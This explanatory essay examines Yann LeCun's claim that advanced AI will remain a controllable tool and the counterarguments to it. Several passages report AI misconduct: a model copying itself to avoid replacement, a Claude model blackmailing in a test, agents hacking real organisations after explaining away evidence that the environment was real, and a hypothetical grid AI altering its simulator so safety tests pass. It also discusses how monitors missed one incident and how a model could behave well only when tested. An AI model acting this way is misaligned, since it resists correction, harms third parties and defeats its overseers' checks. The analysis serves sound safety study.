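# Yann LeCun's view that advanced AI will be a subservient, controllable tool

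## LeCun's claim that intelligence brings no wish to dominate

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist who helped found deep learning, the practice of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, which nearly all of today's AI uses. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He was chief AI scientist at Meta until the end of 2025 and then founded AMI Labs, which builds world models, systems that predict the state of the world after an action. After meeting him, Forlini (2026) noted in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he is the only one of the three prizewinners who is not deeply worried about where AI is going.

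Three terms recur in the dispute over LeCun's view. An objective is the quantity that a system chooses its actions to maximise or minimise. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend it to pursue. A large language model (LLM) is a model trained to predict text, and LLMs underlie most AI assistants and agents in 2026.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. They compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal that already has the drive to dominate but don't create it. At worst, they write, armies of superintelligent robots might fight a world war, but the robots would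 still "remain under our command".

LeCun made the argument in a 2023 social media post, reported in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*. He had "no doubt" that AI would one day exceed people in every domain they can handle, but he wrote that humans would still be the apex species, because the apex species is the one that sets the agenda. In *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), his slides for a lecture at Harvard, he wrote that the systems he has in mind "will be made subservient to humans". A year later, at a conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia, he described a future in which everyone has a superintelligent staff and "we're going to be their boss", as reported in *‘We’re Going to Be Their Boss’* (Shibu, 2025). He said much the same in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation about AI in science.

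LeCun agrees with his opponents that AI could surpass human intelligence, but he denies that it would want to be in charge.

### The argument from evolution

Put together from these texts, the argument has four premises:

1. Drives such as the wish to survive or to rule come from natural selection, which built them into animals because they helped the animals to leave offspring.
2. The drive to dominate belongs to social species that live in hierarchies, such as chimpanzees and baboons. Orangutans are clever and lack it, so it does not come with intelligence.
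3. Machines did not pass through natural selection and therefore start without such drives.
4. People will design the machines and choose their objectives, and they will choose obedience.

Animal behaviour is more varied than LeCun's later versions of the claim suggest. In an interview with Griffiths (2023), he said that orangutans have no desire to dominate anybody. He and Zador had earlier written in Scientific American that male orangutans sometimes fight over females, that male elephants frequently fight for dominance, and that the behaviour seems to follow testosterone more closely than intelligence. These exceptions barely weaken his argument, because one intelligent animal without the drive to dominate is enough to show that intelligence can exist without it. Female Asian elephants are among the most intelligent animals on Earth and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy.

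Many of the people who fear AI would agree with LeCun that intelligence does not determine what a mind wants, an idea they call the orthogonality thesis. It does not reassure them, because it also means that intelligence does not bring good aims.

A machine with no wish to dominate could still do harm. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who has campaigned for a pause in AI development, told Griffiths that when humans drove other species to extinction, they usually meant them no harm. People cleared a rainforest for money, and the animals living there died as a side effect. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Boudry (2025) describes a related worry, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's "gorilla problem". Gorillas are stronger than we are but live at our mercy because we are cleverer. No one supposes that humans have a special urge to rule gorillas. LeCun's observation that the smartest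 people seldom lead or want to is fair, but it compares members of one species with roughly similar abilities, while the gorilla problem concerns a gap between species. A machine might also seek control as an instrumental goal, only because control helps with some other task.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the premise that machines did not evolve is already false, even though engineers build them. His paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs Over Humans*, which Boudry summarises and disputes, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and the traits affect how many descendants they leave. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three, because many different models compete, GPT-3 descends from GPT-2, and firms build on the models that win customers and drop the rest. He concludes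 that rivalry between companies and between armies will favour agents that deceive, seek power and observe few moral limits, because such agents will be the most effective.

Boudry, who worked out his answer with the philosopher Simon Friederich, accepts that Lewontin's conditions hold but rejects the conclusion. Dogs meet the conditions too, and most dogs are meek. Blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, but breeders choose which animals reproduce and so get the traits they want, including aggression in pit bulls. AI developers are like breeders because they decide which models to build and release. Fierce competition between sellers doesn't have to make the product aggressive either. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer because passengers insist on it. Even a hostile state that wanted killer robots would not want ones that turned on their maker.

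This is a good answer to the claim that the market is already breeding selfish machines, but it is weaker as a guarantee. Boudry himself quotes Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Developers have the same limitation. They keep the models that behave well in their tests, so a model that behaved well only in tests would get through. Customers couldn't react to the problem as airline passengers can react to news of a crash, because they cannot see a disposition that has not yet shown itself. Boudry grants that superintelligent AIs could well evolve a lust for dominance if anyone let them compete in a truly Darwinian setting. His disagreement with Hendrycks is therefore about how firmly, and for how long, people will control which systems get copied.

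LeCun does not discuss Hendrycks's argument in the 2023 interview, the Harvard slides or the conversation with Manyika. He comes closest to a reply in a remark to Griffiths: "If they're dangerous, people will not want them." He gave the example of nuclear-powered cars, which people seriously considered in the 1950s and then dropped as too dangerous. If safe AI turns out to be impossible, he said, "we're just not going to build it." A single decision-maker can choose to stop, but Tegmark, in his own interview for the same series, described many rivals. In his account, a company that refuses to hand decisions to AI loses to one that does, and the same is true of armies and governments. People lose control in this scenario even though nobody builds a selfish machine or wants a dangerous one.

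A machine can also pick up the habits of an evolved creature without evolving. LLMs learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in collections of text that LeCun's slides put at one to two trillion tokens. Most of that text was written by people, who wanted to stay alive, get promoted and take revenge. A model that predicts their writing well can also produce what someone with those wants would do next. Boudry remarks that cattle still kick and bleat in distress after thousands of years of breeding, because breeders started from wild animals and never fully removed the instinct. Human writing may play the same role for an LLM as wild ancestors did for cattle. Imitating a drive is arguably different from having it, but the difference may be little help to the owner of a machine that acts on the imitation.

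LeCun largely concedes this point. He lists "Behaving properly" among the things that LLMs do badly, and says this is because they mimic behaviours from the training set. He told Griffiths that they are "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that they would disappear within five years, by the middle of 2028. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he still considered them a dead end in July 2026. His answer is to abandon LLMs for a different design with guardrails built in. That is consistent, but it narrows the claim a great deal, because the claim then applies only to a kind of machine that nobody had built when he made the argument. He acknowledged this himself when he said "we don't know if it works."

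LeCun has since sounded less worried about LLMs. At a press event in Seoul in October 2026, he said that developers can fine-tune LLMs (train them further on chosen examples) not to give dangerous answers, and that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). In the Harvard slides, he had called for systems that are safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". The two statements are compatible if fine-tuning is enough to make weak systems safe but not strong ones. In that case, however, his calm about today's LLMs rests partly on their weakness, even if his view of future machines does not.

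The argument depends most on its last premise, that designers will choose the objectives. Choosing an objective is easier than getting a machine to pursue what its designers meant by it, which is the alignment problem. LeCun gives two short answers to that problem in his slides. One is trial and error in sandboxes, computing environments sealed off from the outside world. The other is a comparison with lawmaking, by which societies already design objectives for people and for "superhuman entities" (presumably companies and states). It is a candid comparison, since companies often obey the letter of a law but defeat its purpose, and legislators then have to amend it. Both methods work as long as mistakes are visible and small enough to correct. LeCun expects they will be. He told Griffiths that no one will switch on a machine one day and find it superintelligent, because engineers will begin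 with systems well below human level and make them smarter step by step. Someone who expects faster progress, or errors that stay hidden until the machine is powerful, has much less reason to accept the premise.

### What keeps a clever staff loyal

LeCun compares future AI to staff who work for a leader. In the 2023 post, he wrote that politicians and business leaders often have advisers who are smarter than they are, and that most of those advisers have no desire to take the leader's place. In the conversation with Manyika, he compares the scientist to a doctoral supervisor and the AI to a student, but notes that a doctoral student, unlike the AI, is meant to become autonomous in the end.

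Arrangements like these usually work, but a lack of ambition is only part of the reason. Staff lose their pay if they quit, and courts can punish them if they steal or commit fraud. They also grew up in much the same society as their boss, so they interpret incomplete instructions sensibly and may refuse monstrous ones. And each of them can do only one person's work, so they would need many accomplices to take over anything. Even so, army commanders have overthrown many rulers they served.

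An AI system does not need money, so its objective has to provide the motivation that wages provide for people. The law can constrain the company that makes or runs the system, but it has little direct control over the system itself. LeCun's own argument weakens his comparison here, because the threat of prison or dismissal works on people who care about their future, and a machine with no survival instinct would lack that motive.

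Shared norms carry over to AI in part. LLMs absorb a good deal of human decency from text, along with the bad, and engineers would have to build the norms into other designs some other way. Limited power is the hardest restraint to keep. The staff that LeCun promised at the Nvidia conference is superintelligent by definition, and software runs fast and copies easily. Owners can still restrict its access, and LeCun told Griffiths that early systems would sit in a sandbox where people could turn them off. But engineers have to build and maintain those limits, while a human employee's power is already limited. When Forlini asked about that year's incidents with rogue AI agents, LeCun blamed "leaky" sandboxes. In LeCun and Manyika, he advises anyone who manages researchers to allow them "a very long leash" and get out of their way, which a boss can safely do with people because the other restraints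 are still there.

Machines ought to be easier to manage than people in one respect. LeCun thinks the designers of AI will decide what it wants, which no employer can do with a new recruit. If he is right, wages and courts hardly matter for controlling AI. But the office comparison then shows only that people can direct subordinates who are somewhat cleverer than they are and otherwise much like them. Beyond that, his argument depends on whether the designers get the objectives right.

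### The Munk debate

LeCun defended the view in a debate before a live audience in Toronto on 22 June 2023. The motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat", meaning a threat to the survival of humanity or its civilisation. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against Bengio and Tegmark, who supported the motion.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. The voting system then broke down, so the organisers took the second vote by email. An early count put support at 61%, but Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a three-point swing and a win for the con team, which implies about 64%. LeCun's side won because the winner is the side that moves more people, though nearly two thirds of the voters still disagreed with it. Such a small shift is weak evidence that anyone changed their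 mind, since part of the audience may have skipped the email vote.

The winners also disagreed with each other. Mitchell mainly argued that superhuman AI is too far off to take seriously now, a view that LeCun does not seem to share, as a commentator observed in *Munk Debate on AI*. A listener could therefore vote against the motion because of Mitchell's argument and still think LeCun's was wrong.

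The main confusion between LeCun and his opponents was over whether a judgment of the threat should count safety work that nobody had done yet. LeCun had told Griffiths before the debate that AI safety is "just another engineering problem", like making turbojets safe, and that demanding a solution now is like demanding safe turbojets in 1930. Jets became safe after engineers put enormous resources into making them so. LeCun assumed that AI would get the same effort and concluded that there was no existential threat. Bengio and Tegmark thought that people still had to decide to make that effort, and would do so only if they first admitted the threat. Both sides could have accepted that advanced AI would be dangerous without the work and safe if the work succeeded. They disagreed about how likely it was to succeed in time, a question the audience was not asked to vote on.

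## Whether an ordinary goal can make a machine resist its owners

An instrumental goal is a goal that an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Someone who wants to become a surgeon, for example, also wants to pass chemistry, whether or not they enjoy it. Many AI researchers think that a few instrumental goals, such as staying switched on and gathering resources, would help with almost any task, an idea they call instrumental convergence. If they are right, a machine that starts with no urge to survive, as LeCun says it would, could still resist shutdown.

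LeCun debated this question publicly in 2019, in the comments under his Facebook post of his Scientific American article. Stuart Russell, Bengio, Zador and several others joined in. Pace (2019) preserved the thread in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

### The coffee robot

Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, moves from state to state and collects rewards. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, but the robot has a button that disables the human. The robot's best plan therefore includes pressing the button, even though Russell built in no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

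Suppose the coffee is worth V to the robot and the chance of shutdown before it finishes is p. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is (1 − p)V. If it presses the button, it gets V, so pressing gains it pV. With V = 1 and p = 0.01, the gain is only 0.01, but the robot still presses because there is no penalty for doing so. A designer can prevent this by adding a penalty of 10 for pressing, which would make pressing 9.99 worse for the robot than leaving the human alone.

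That penalty works until V passes 1,000, where pV reaches 10. At V = 10,000 the gain is 100, so the robot gains a net 90 by pressing the button. The designer could raise the penalty or ban the button, but either fix covers only the actions the designer thought of. The robot might also be able to lock the door so that the human can't reach the switch. If nobody penalised that, the robot gains the full pV, and locking the door is the better plan whether V is 1 or 10,000.

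Zador questioned whether attacking the human is optimal. He argued that a robot that is not omnipotent takes a considerable risk by attacking, because people will retaliate. In the same calculation, if the attack fails with probability q and the robot then loses the coffee, the expected value of attacking is (1 − q)V. Without any penalty, the robot gains by attacking only when q is smaller than p. At p = 0.01, it would have to succeed more than 99 times in 100, however much the coffee is worth. This protects people against a clumsy machine, but the protection weakens as machines get more capable. It also weakens as shutdown becomes more likely, because a machine that faces certain shutdown has little to lose by trying.

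Zador added that an omnipotent robot would have gentler options, such as a forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

### LeCun's five replies

LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people are clever enough to build superintelligent machines but stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He gave five reasons.

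The first was that the incentive ends with the task, because a robot that has delivered the coffee has no further reason to stay switched on. This is true of errands, and it is a good reason to give machines tasks of that kind. It helps less with a task that has no natural end. Elliot Olds, who began the discussion, had given the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market.

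LeCun's second reply was that designers would put safeguard terms in the objective. He compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, which would kill people but which he thought no one would have reason to build. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many caveats to add each one, a problem the locked door illustrates on a small scale.

LeCun also expected any competent designer to include a way of adding new terms to a machine's objective if it misbehaves. But as with an off switch, a machine that maximises its current objective can gain by preventing such a change, because it will usually do worse by that objective afterwards. LeCun thought machines would be much easier to correct than people, because engineers can modify the objective directly, while parents and lawmakers have to rely on teaching and punishment. Bengio agreed, but worried that a system cleverer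 than people might prevent them from correcting it. LeCun suggested that equally powerful AI could set the objectives, much as one neural network evaluates another's output in some training methods. Bengio replied that networks trained to evaluate others tend to be biased.

LeCun's remaining replies concern what people could do if the safeguards failed. He pointed out that even a superintelligent machine has physical needs and can be physically attacked, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent person. This is more convincing for a robot than for software that can run on many computers. He also proposed building a second machine solely to neutralise the first. With similar computing resources, he said, the second would win every time because "specialized machines always beat general ones". That rule is reasonable for chess, where both sides have to play the same game, but a rogue machine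 could choose a different contest. Bengio took Russell's objection to be that the defending machines would be armed and might have bad objectives themselves. LeCun said they would be more like police than soldiers, with authority only over AI systems.

LeCun also argued from animals that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hard-wired ones, since orangutans would otherwise try to dominate. But orangutans may have little to gain from dominating. In a machine that maximises an objective, the strength of an instrumental goal depends on how much it contributes to that objective. This contribution, pV in the coffee example, can be negligible or enormous.

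LeCun and Russell also argued about Facebook, LeCun's own employer. LeCun wrote that people need a way to change objectives quickly, and noted that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this supported his own argument, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that was not very clever but was extremely powerful, since it reached billions of people for hours every day. LeCun replied that the story was unremarkable because the company had taken measures to correct the bad side effects once they emerged.

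Both had a point, but the case doesn't show which of them is right. Facebook's engineers could change the objective because their software had no plan that depended on keeping the old one, whereas Russell is worried about machines that have such plans.

By the end, LeCun thought they agreed on a good deal, including that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects emerge. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system with a bad objective that people could not modify and enough power to threaten humanity. Bengio suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and that Russell would not.

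### What the theorems add

Zador had compared the killer robot to answering X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but strange. So it matters how many objectives would make resistance the best plan. In 2021, the AI researcher Alex Turner and four colleagues proved theorems about this.

Suppose that shutdown leads to one final state, while staying on gives the machine a choice of 99 others. If someone assigns values to the 100 states at random, the machine will have to stay on to reach the best one in 99 cases out of 100. Turner and colleagues generalised this to environments with certain symmetries, where one choice keeps open a larger set of otherwise similar options. For most objectives in such an environment, the optimal policy keeps those options open, which they called seeking power.

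The theorems' conditions limit how strongly they count against LeCun's view. Designers do not choose objectives at random, and LeCun's argument is that they will choose sensible ones. The theorems also describe optimal behaviour, whereas a system trained with rewards may not try to maximise them, or may not find the best way to do so. Still, it is hard to keep calling resistance to shutdown a rare anomaly, and designers have to select against it, at least in machines that plan well.

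A newer proof, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), concerns how much designers would have to specify. It covers objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the machine achieved them. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. In the paper's model, the designer gives the machine an approximation of what people want, fixed in advance. A very capable machine then learns how the world works and picks the plan that scores best. The result counts as catastrophic if its value to people falls below a threshold. That threshold lies somewhere between the value they could expect from a machine acting at random, which is useless but mostly harmless, and the value they could expect from a capable machine with an arbitrary objective.

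Their main theorem puts a lower limit on the information that a safe objective must contain:

bits needed ≥ K / a

Here a is the average chance, across the environments a capable machine might face, that it could bring about the most attainable outcome. K grows as safe outcomes become rarer. If a is one in a million, the designer needs at least a million times K bits, because the machine may be unable to reach a particular safe outcome and the objective therefore has to cover a long list of alternatives.

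Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who spots either trick can forbid it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that no one can list every such trick beforehand.

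The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. People's values are more predictable than that, since anyone who knows that a blackout in one city is bad can guess that a blackout in the next city is bad too. An extended version lets the machine generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, which is still a harsh assumption. So the result is a serious problem for LeCun's second reply but does not refute it. It does not address his third reply, because the objective in the model never changes, and Marklund and colleagues leave continual updating to future work. They also prove that a crude objective can produce good results if designers limit the machine's capabilities.

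They also point out that developers usually deploy today's models with fixed parameters, and that these models do not explicitly optimise an outcome-based objective in use. LeCun's proposed machine would choose its actions by their predicted results, so in that respect the theory fits his design better than it fits the LLMs he wants to replace.

### Evidence from models

In 2019 LeCun said that essentially no AI system was autonomous and compared the dispute to "arguing about the sex of angels". AI agents now work alone for many hours, so researchers can test the argument on real systems.

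Geoffrey Hinton described one such test in a London lecture in July 2025. Researchers had told a chatbot that they would replace it with a different version on another server, and the chatbot copied itself there. Hinton concluded that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) gives more detail from the transcripts of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The testers had told the model to advance renewable energy in the long term "at all cost", and had said that nothing else mattered. They then gave it a company email announcing that the firm was dropping that goal and replacing the model. The email also explained how the model might copy itself.

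This criticism seriously weakens the idea that chatbots have a survival instinct. It does less damage to the instrumental argument, because the test, like Russell's robot example, combines one overriding goal with no safeguard and a threat of shutdown that would prevent success. Hinton replied to the magazine that an intelligent agent able to create subgoals would realise that it must survive to achieve what people ask of it. He repeated the argument in September 2026, saying of current AI systems, "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). But the test is poor evidence that models work out the need to survive for themselves, since the testers supplied both the motive and the method. A single transcript also does not show how often a model would do the same under ordinary instructions.

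Melanie Mitchell, LeCun's partner in the Munk debate, told Quanta Magazine that people don't behave like the robot. If you ask someone for a cup of coffee, they don't start accumulating resources to make sure nobody stops them. That is true, but people have many other goals, and coffee ranks low among them. *Fetch The Coffee!*, a forum post responding to the 2019 exchange, contains a better version of her objection. A machine that can act on any spoken request must already infer much that nobody said, for example that the coffee should not be frozen to prevent spills. It might use the same understanding to recognise that a delivery that kills someone is not a success, so designers could get some safeguards without building them separately. A commenter replied that understanding a request is different from having the right objective, and that the danger comes from whatever the machine is really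 optimising.

LLMs make this defence more plausible than it was in 2019, because they do interpret everyday requests sensibly. But they also learn bad behaviour from text. When Anthropic's model Claude resorted to blackmail in a controlled experiment, the company traced the behaviour to online writing that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If that is correct, the model was imitating a character from that writing, and the experiment is weak evidence that it reasoned from its task to a need to survive. Even so, Mitchell herself said that systems with access to your bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

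### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations during tests, as Fortune (2026) reported. LeCun told Forlini that such incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the labs' poor grasp of cybersecurity.

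Anthropic's first explanation was similar to his. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In July the company called the incidents closer to operational failures. In September, after finding a fourth case, it withdrew that explanation and judged the models' behavior misaligned. It said the models had pursued the task recklessly and reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that their surroundings were real.

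The evidence came partly from replaying the runs with changes. Claude Mythos 5, which behaved worst, had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. When researchers made it clearer that this was false, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped once it identified its target as real, but it carried on in most of the replays. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company from the start and treated the attack as permitted by the exercise. It was much less likely to proceed when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

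Anthropic found no concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. In some cases the models tried to stop the task. Anthropic was assessing its own products, and LeCun would add that the company has an interest in making AI sound dangerous, since it uses the findings to argue for slower development. But it published the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can check the most serious case.

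LeCun's account and Anthropic's are more compatible than they look. The models did real damage while trying to do what the testers had asked. Russell's coffee robot behaves the same way, so it is not very reassuring that the models did "exactly what they've been asked to do." The incidents support Tegmark's and Russell's point that a machine can cause harm while pursuing an ordinary goal, but not the further claim that it will fight its owners to stay switched on, because none of these models did.

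A separate case fits LeCun's explanation less well because the sandbox did not leak. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during testing, as was its normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). LeCun could reasonably call giving it that access bad design as well, and the institute has since changed its practice. But an AI assistant needs access to the outside world to be much use, so at some point it has to behave well without being confined to a sandbox.

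### Trial and error in a sandbox

LeCun's plan for alignment is to find and correct a machine's mistakes inside a sandbox. If he is right about the incidents, the remedy is to build better sandboxes, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its four cases. But his explanation is also a problem for his plan, because it means that leading AI companies could not reliably build the sandboxes the plan requires. Future machines would also be better at finding flaws in them.

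Even if Anthropic is right that the models themselves were at fault, its test results give some support to trial and error. In the company's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two later models behaved in similar ways about 30% of the time across the company's new tests. More alignment training seems to have helped, although the company found no single root cause.

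In the simulated incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might behave better in the real world, or they might convince themselves that a real environment is simulated, as Mythos 5 apparently did. Engineers can't find out which by running more simulations of the same kind. A machine that planned to avoid correction would be even harder to study, because it would have a reason to behave well whenever it thought someone was testing it.

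The method also depends on mistakes being visible, and some of these were not. Nothing in Anthropic's checks before release had indicated misbehaviour this serious. One of its newer monitors, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to class everything as unreal. Other safeguards would have blocked the attack, but the testers had switched them off.

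LeCun expects to have time to fix such problems because he thinks AI will improve step by step, and 박 reported that LeCun still expected this in October 2026. Bengio had already replied in 2019 that gradual growth was what concerned him. As systems become more powerful, he wrote, they find it easier to exploit a flawed objective, and each flaw does more damage, which leaves less time to react. Finding problems can currently take months, even at a company that is looking for them. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company did not find it until August.

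## How objective-driven AI is meant to keep a machine within its limits

LeCun wants machines that predict the results of an action before taking it. His design, objective-driven AI, combines a world model with a cost, a number that scores how bad a predicted state is. The machine looks for the actions with the lowest total cost. The safeguards LeCun described to Russell in 2019 would also be costs, fixed in advance and high enough to make harmful plans a bad choice.

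LeCun set out the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper he offered as a vision rather than a technical result. In his Harvard slides two years later, he called the fixed safeguards "guardrail objectives."

### One planning cycle

Suppose a hospital robot has to take medicine to a ward. Under the 2022 design, it would plan the trip like this:

1. The perception module estimates the current state of the world from the robot's sensors, including where the people are.
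2. The actor, the module that proposes actions, suggests a sequence, such as driving straight down the corridor.
3. The world model predicts the state that would follow each action.
4. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and the robot repeats the prediction and scoring until it settles on a cheap plan.
6. The robot carries out the first action or two, looks again and makes a new plan.

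Engineers call this method model-predictive control and have used it since the 1950s. In LeCun's version, by contrast, the machine learns its world model, and part of its cost, from data. He also wants every module to be differentiable, so that the actor can calculate how a small change in the plan would change the cost, then adjust the plan accordingly.

The cost of a state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

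IC(s) = Σ uᵢICᵢ(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, the hard-wired part, which LeCun compares to innate drives. It is a weighted sum of terms, such as one for physical damage and one for a low battery, with weights uᵢ. TC is the trainable cost, which comes from a module called the critic and has weighted terms of its own. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost from past states in memory and the intrinsic costs that followed them. The robot can then recognise, without simulating the whole trip, that a crowded corridor usually leads to trouble. Another module, the configurator, prepares all the others for the task. It can direct the critic towards a subgoal, such as reaching the lift, and it sets the weights.

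The Harvard slides simplify this to two kinds of objective. A task objective measures how far the predicted final state is from the goal, while guardrail objectives score every state along the way. The guardrails correspond to hard-wired terms in the intrinsic cost. The task objective has no exact counterpart in the 2022 formulas, but it resembles a critic that the configurator has set up for a particular goal. For long tasks, LeCun arranges several planners in levels. In his example of a trip from New York to Paris, the top level plans to get to the airport and a lower one plans to go down to the street and find a taxi, with guardrails at every level.

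### Penalties and hard limits

Say the hospital robot has two plans. The fast one goes through a crowded corridor and has a task cost of 1, but the robot would bump into a patient, which has a guardrail cost of 1. The slow one goes around, with a task cost of 3 and a guardrail cost of 0. The robot's choice depends on the weight of the guardrail and on how well the robot detects the harm:

| Situation | Fast plan | Slow plan | Robot chooses |
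|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail weight 10 | 1 + 10 × 1 = 11 | 3 | Slow |
| Guardrail weight 1 | 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 | 3 | Fast |
| Weight 10, but the detector reads the harm as 0.1 | 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2 | 3 | Fast |

With an accurate detector, any weight above 2 protects the patient. A weight of 10 protects the patient only if the detector reads the harm as more than 0.2. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes underestimated costs like this one from omitted objectives, where nobody specified the harm. Better predictions do not fix an omitted objective, so a machine needs a complete list of harms as well as accurate predictions of them.

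Planning also makes a detector less reliable than its average accuracy suggests. Suppose the robot considers 1,000 harmful plans and the detector catches 99% of them. The other ten look safe. If harmful shortcuts tend to be quicker, the planner will probably choose one of those ten, because it looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty, and they are quick and escape the penalty for harm.

Unlike a penalty, a hard constraint rejects any plan whose predicted harm exceeds a limit, however good the plan is for the task. With a limit of 0.5, the robot would reject the fast plan whatever the weights were. But if the detector measures the harm as 0.1, the plan passes and wins by 1 to 3. A hard constraint therefore removes the need to weight harm against the task, but it still depends on detecting the harm correctly.

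LeCun's formulas describe penalties, since the planner minimises a sum and the safety terms are labelled "guardrail costs" in his slides. His claims sound more like descriptions of constraints. In the slides, he says that guardrails "ensure safety" and can make machines "safe by construction". He told Newsweek that with such systems, "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*. In the 2022 paper, he treats satisfying constraints and minimising energy, his other word for cost, as roughly equivalent. They are the same only if the penalty for breaking a rule exceeds anything the machine could gain by it. An infinite penalty would guarantee that. It would not suit a planner that relies on smooth changes in cost, but the slides also allow for other search methods that could handle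 it.

Uncertainty raises a similar choice. According to the slides, a machine could plan for the average case or the worst case. On average, a 1% chance of a harm rated 100 counts the same as a certain harm rated 1, so an average-case planner may accept a small risk of disaster. A worst-case planner would avoid that risk, but a robot that planned this way might never leave a room, because something terrible could happen in any corridor.

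### Why LeCun expects this to be safer than an LLM

Fine-tuning makes an LLM less likely to give harmful answers in situations like those in its training, but an unusual request may still get one. LeCun's machine would check each plan against its guardrails when choosing what to do, even in situations it wasn't trained for. Engineers would also know where the guardrail was and could test it separately. This is a good reason to prefer safety "By design, not by fine-tuning". But the difference is smaller than the slogan suggests, because a detector for anything as complicated as harm would itself be a neural network trained on examples, and it could also fail on unusual cases.

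The slides also contain an argument that errors doom LLMs. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token had a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer would be correct 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

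The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every token carries the same independent risk and that an answer can never recover from a mistake. Errors cluster at the difficult steps, and a model can detect a wrong step, or run a program it has written and fix it. LLM agents now work for many hours and produce far more than 1,000 tokens. If a model completes a 100,000-token task correctly half the time, the formula implies an error rate of about seven in a million tokens. Either error rates have become tiny or the models correct themselves, and in both cases LeCun was too pessimistic.

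LeCun could say that agents which use tools and check their work are the redesign he asked for, but they are still built on LLMs, which he calls a dead end. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that current AI merely reproduces human knowledge, except in mathematics and software, as 박 reported. A single wrong step can ruin a long proof or program, so by his formula, LLMs should have done worst in these fields. However, a proof checker or a test can catch the mistake.

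The formula concerns whether an answer is correct, not whether it is safe. Correct instructions for making a poison are dangerous, and wrong answers are often harmless. Fine-tuning against dangerous answers, which LeCun said in Seoul was possible, can therefore work even if the model still makes some errors.

### How fixed the guardrails are

LeCun's paper requires the intrinsic cost to be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside modification can make the machine drift towards bad behaviour. But the paper also lets the configurator set the weights uᵢ, so that the machine can focus on different subgoals at different times. Lowering a guardrail's weight from 10 to 1 could defeat it without altering the guardrail itself.

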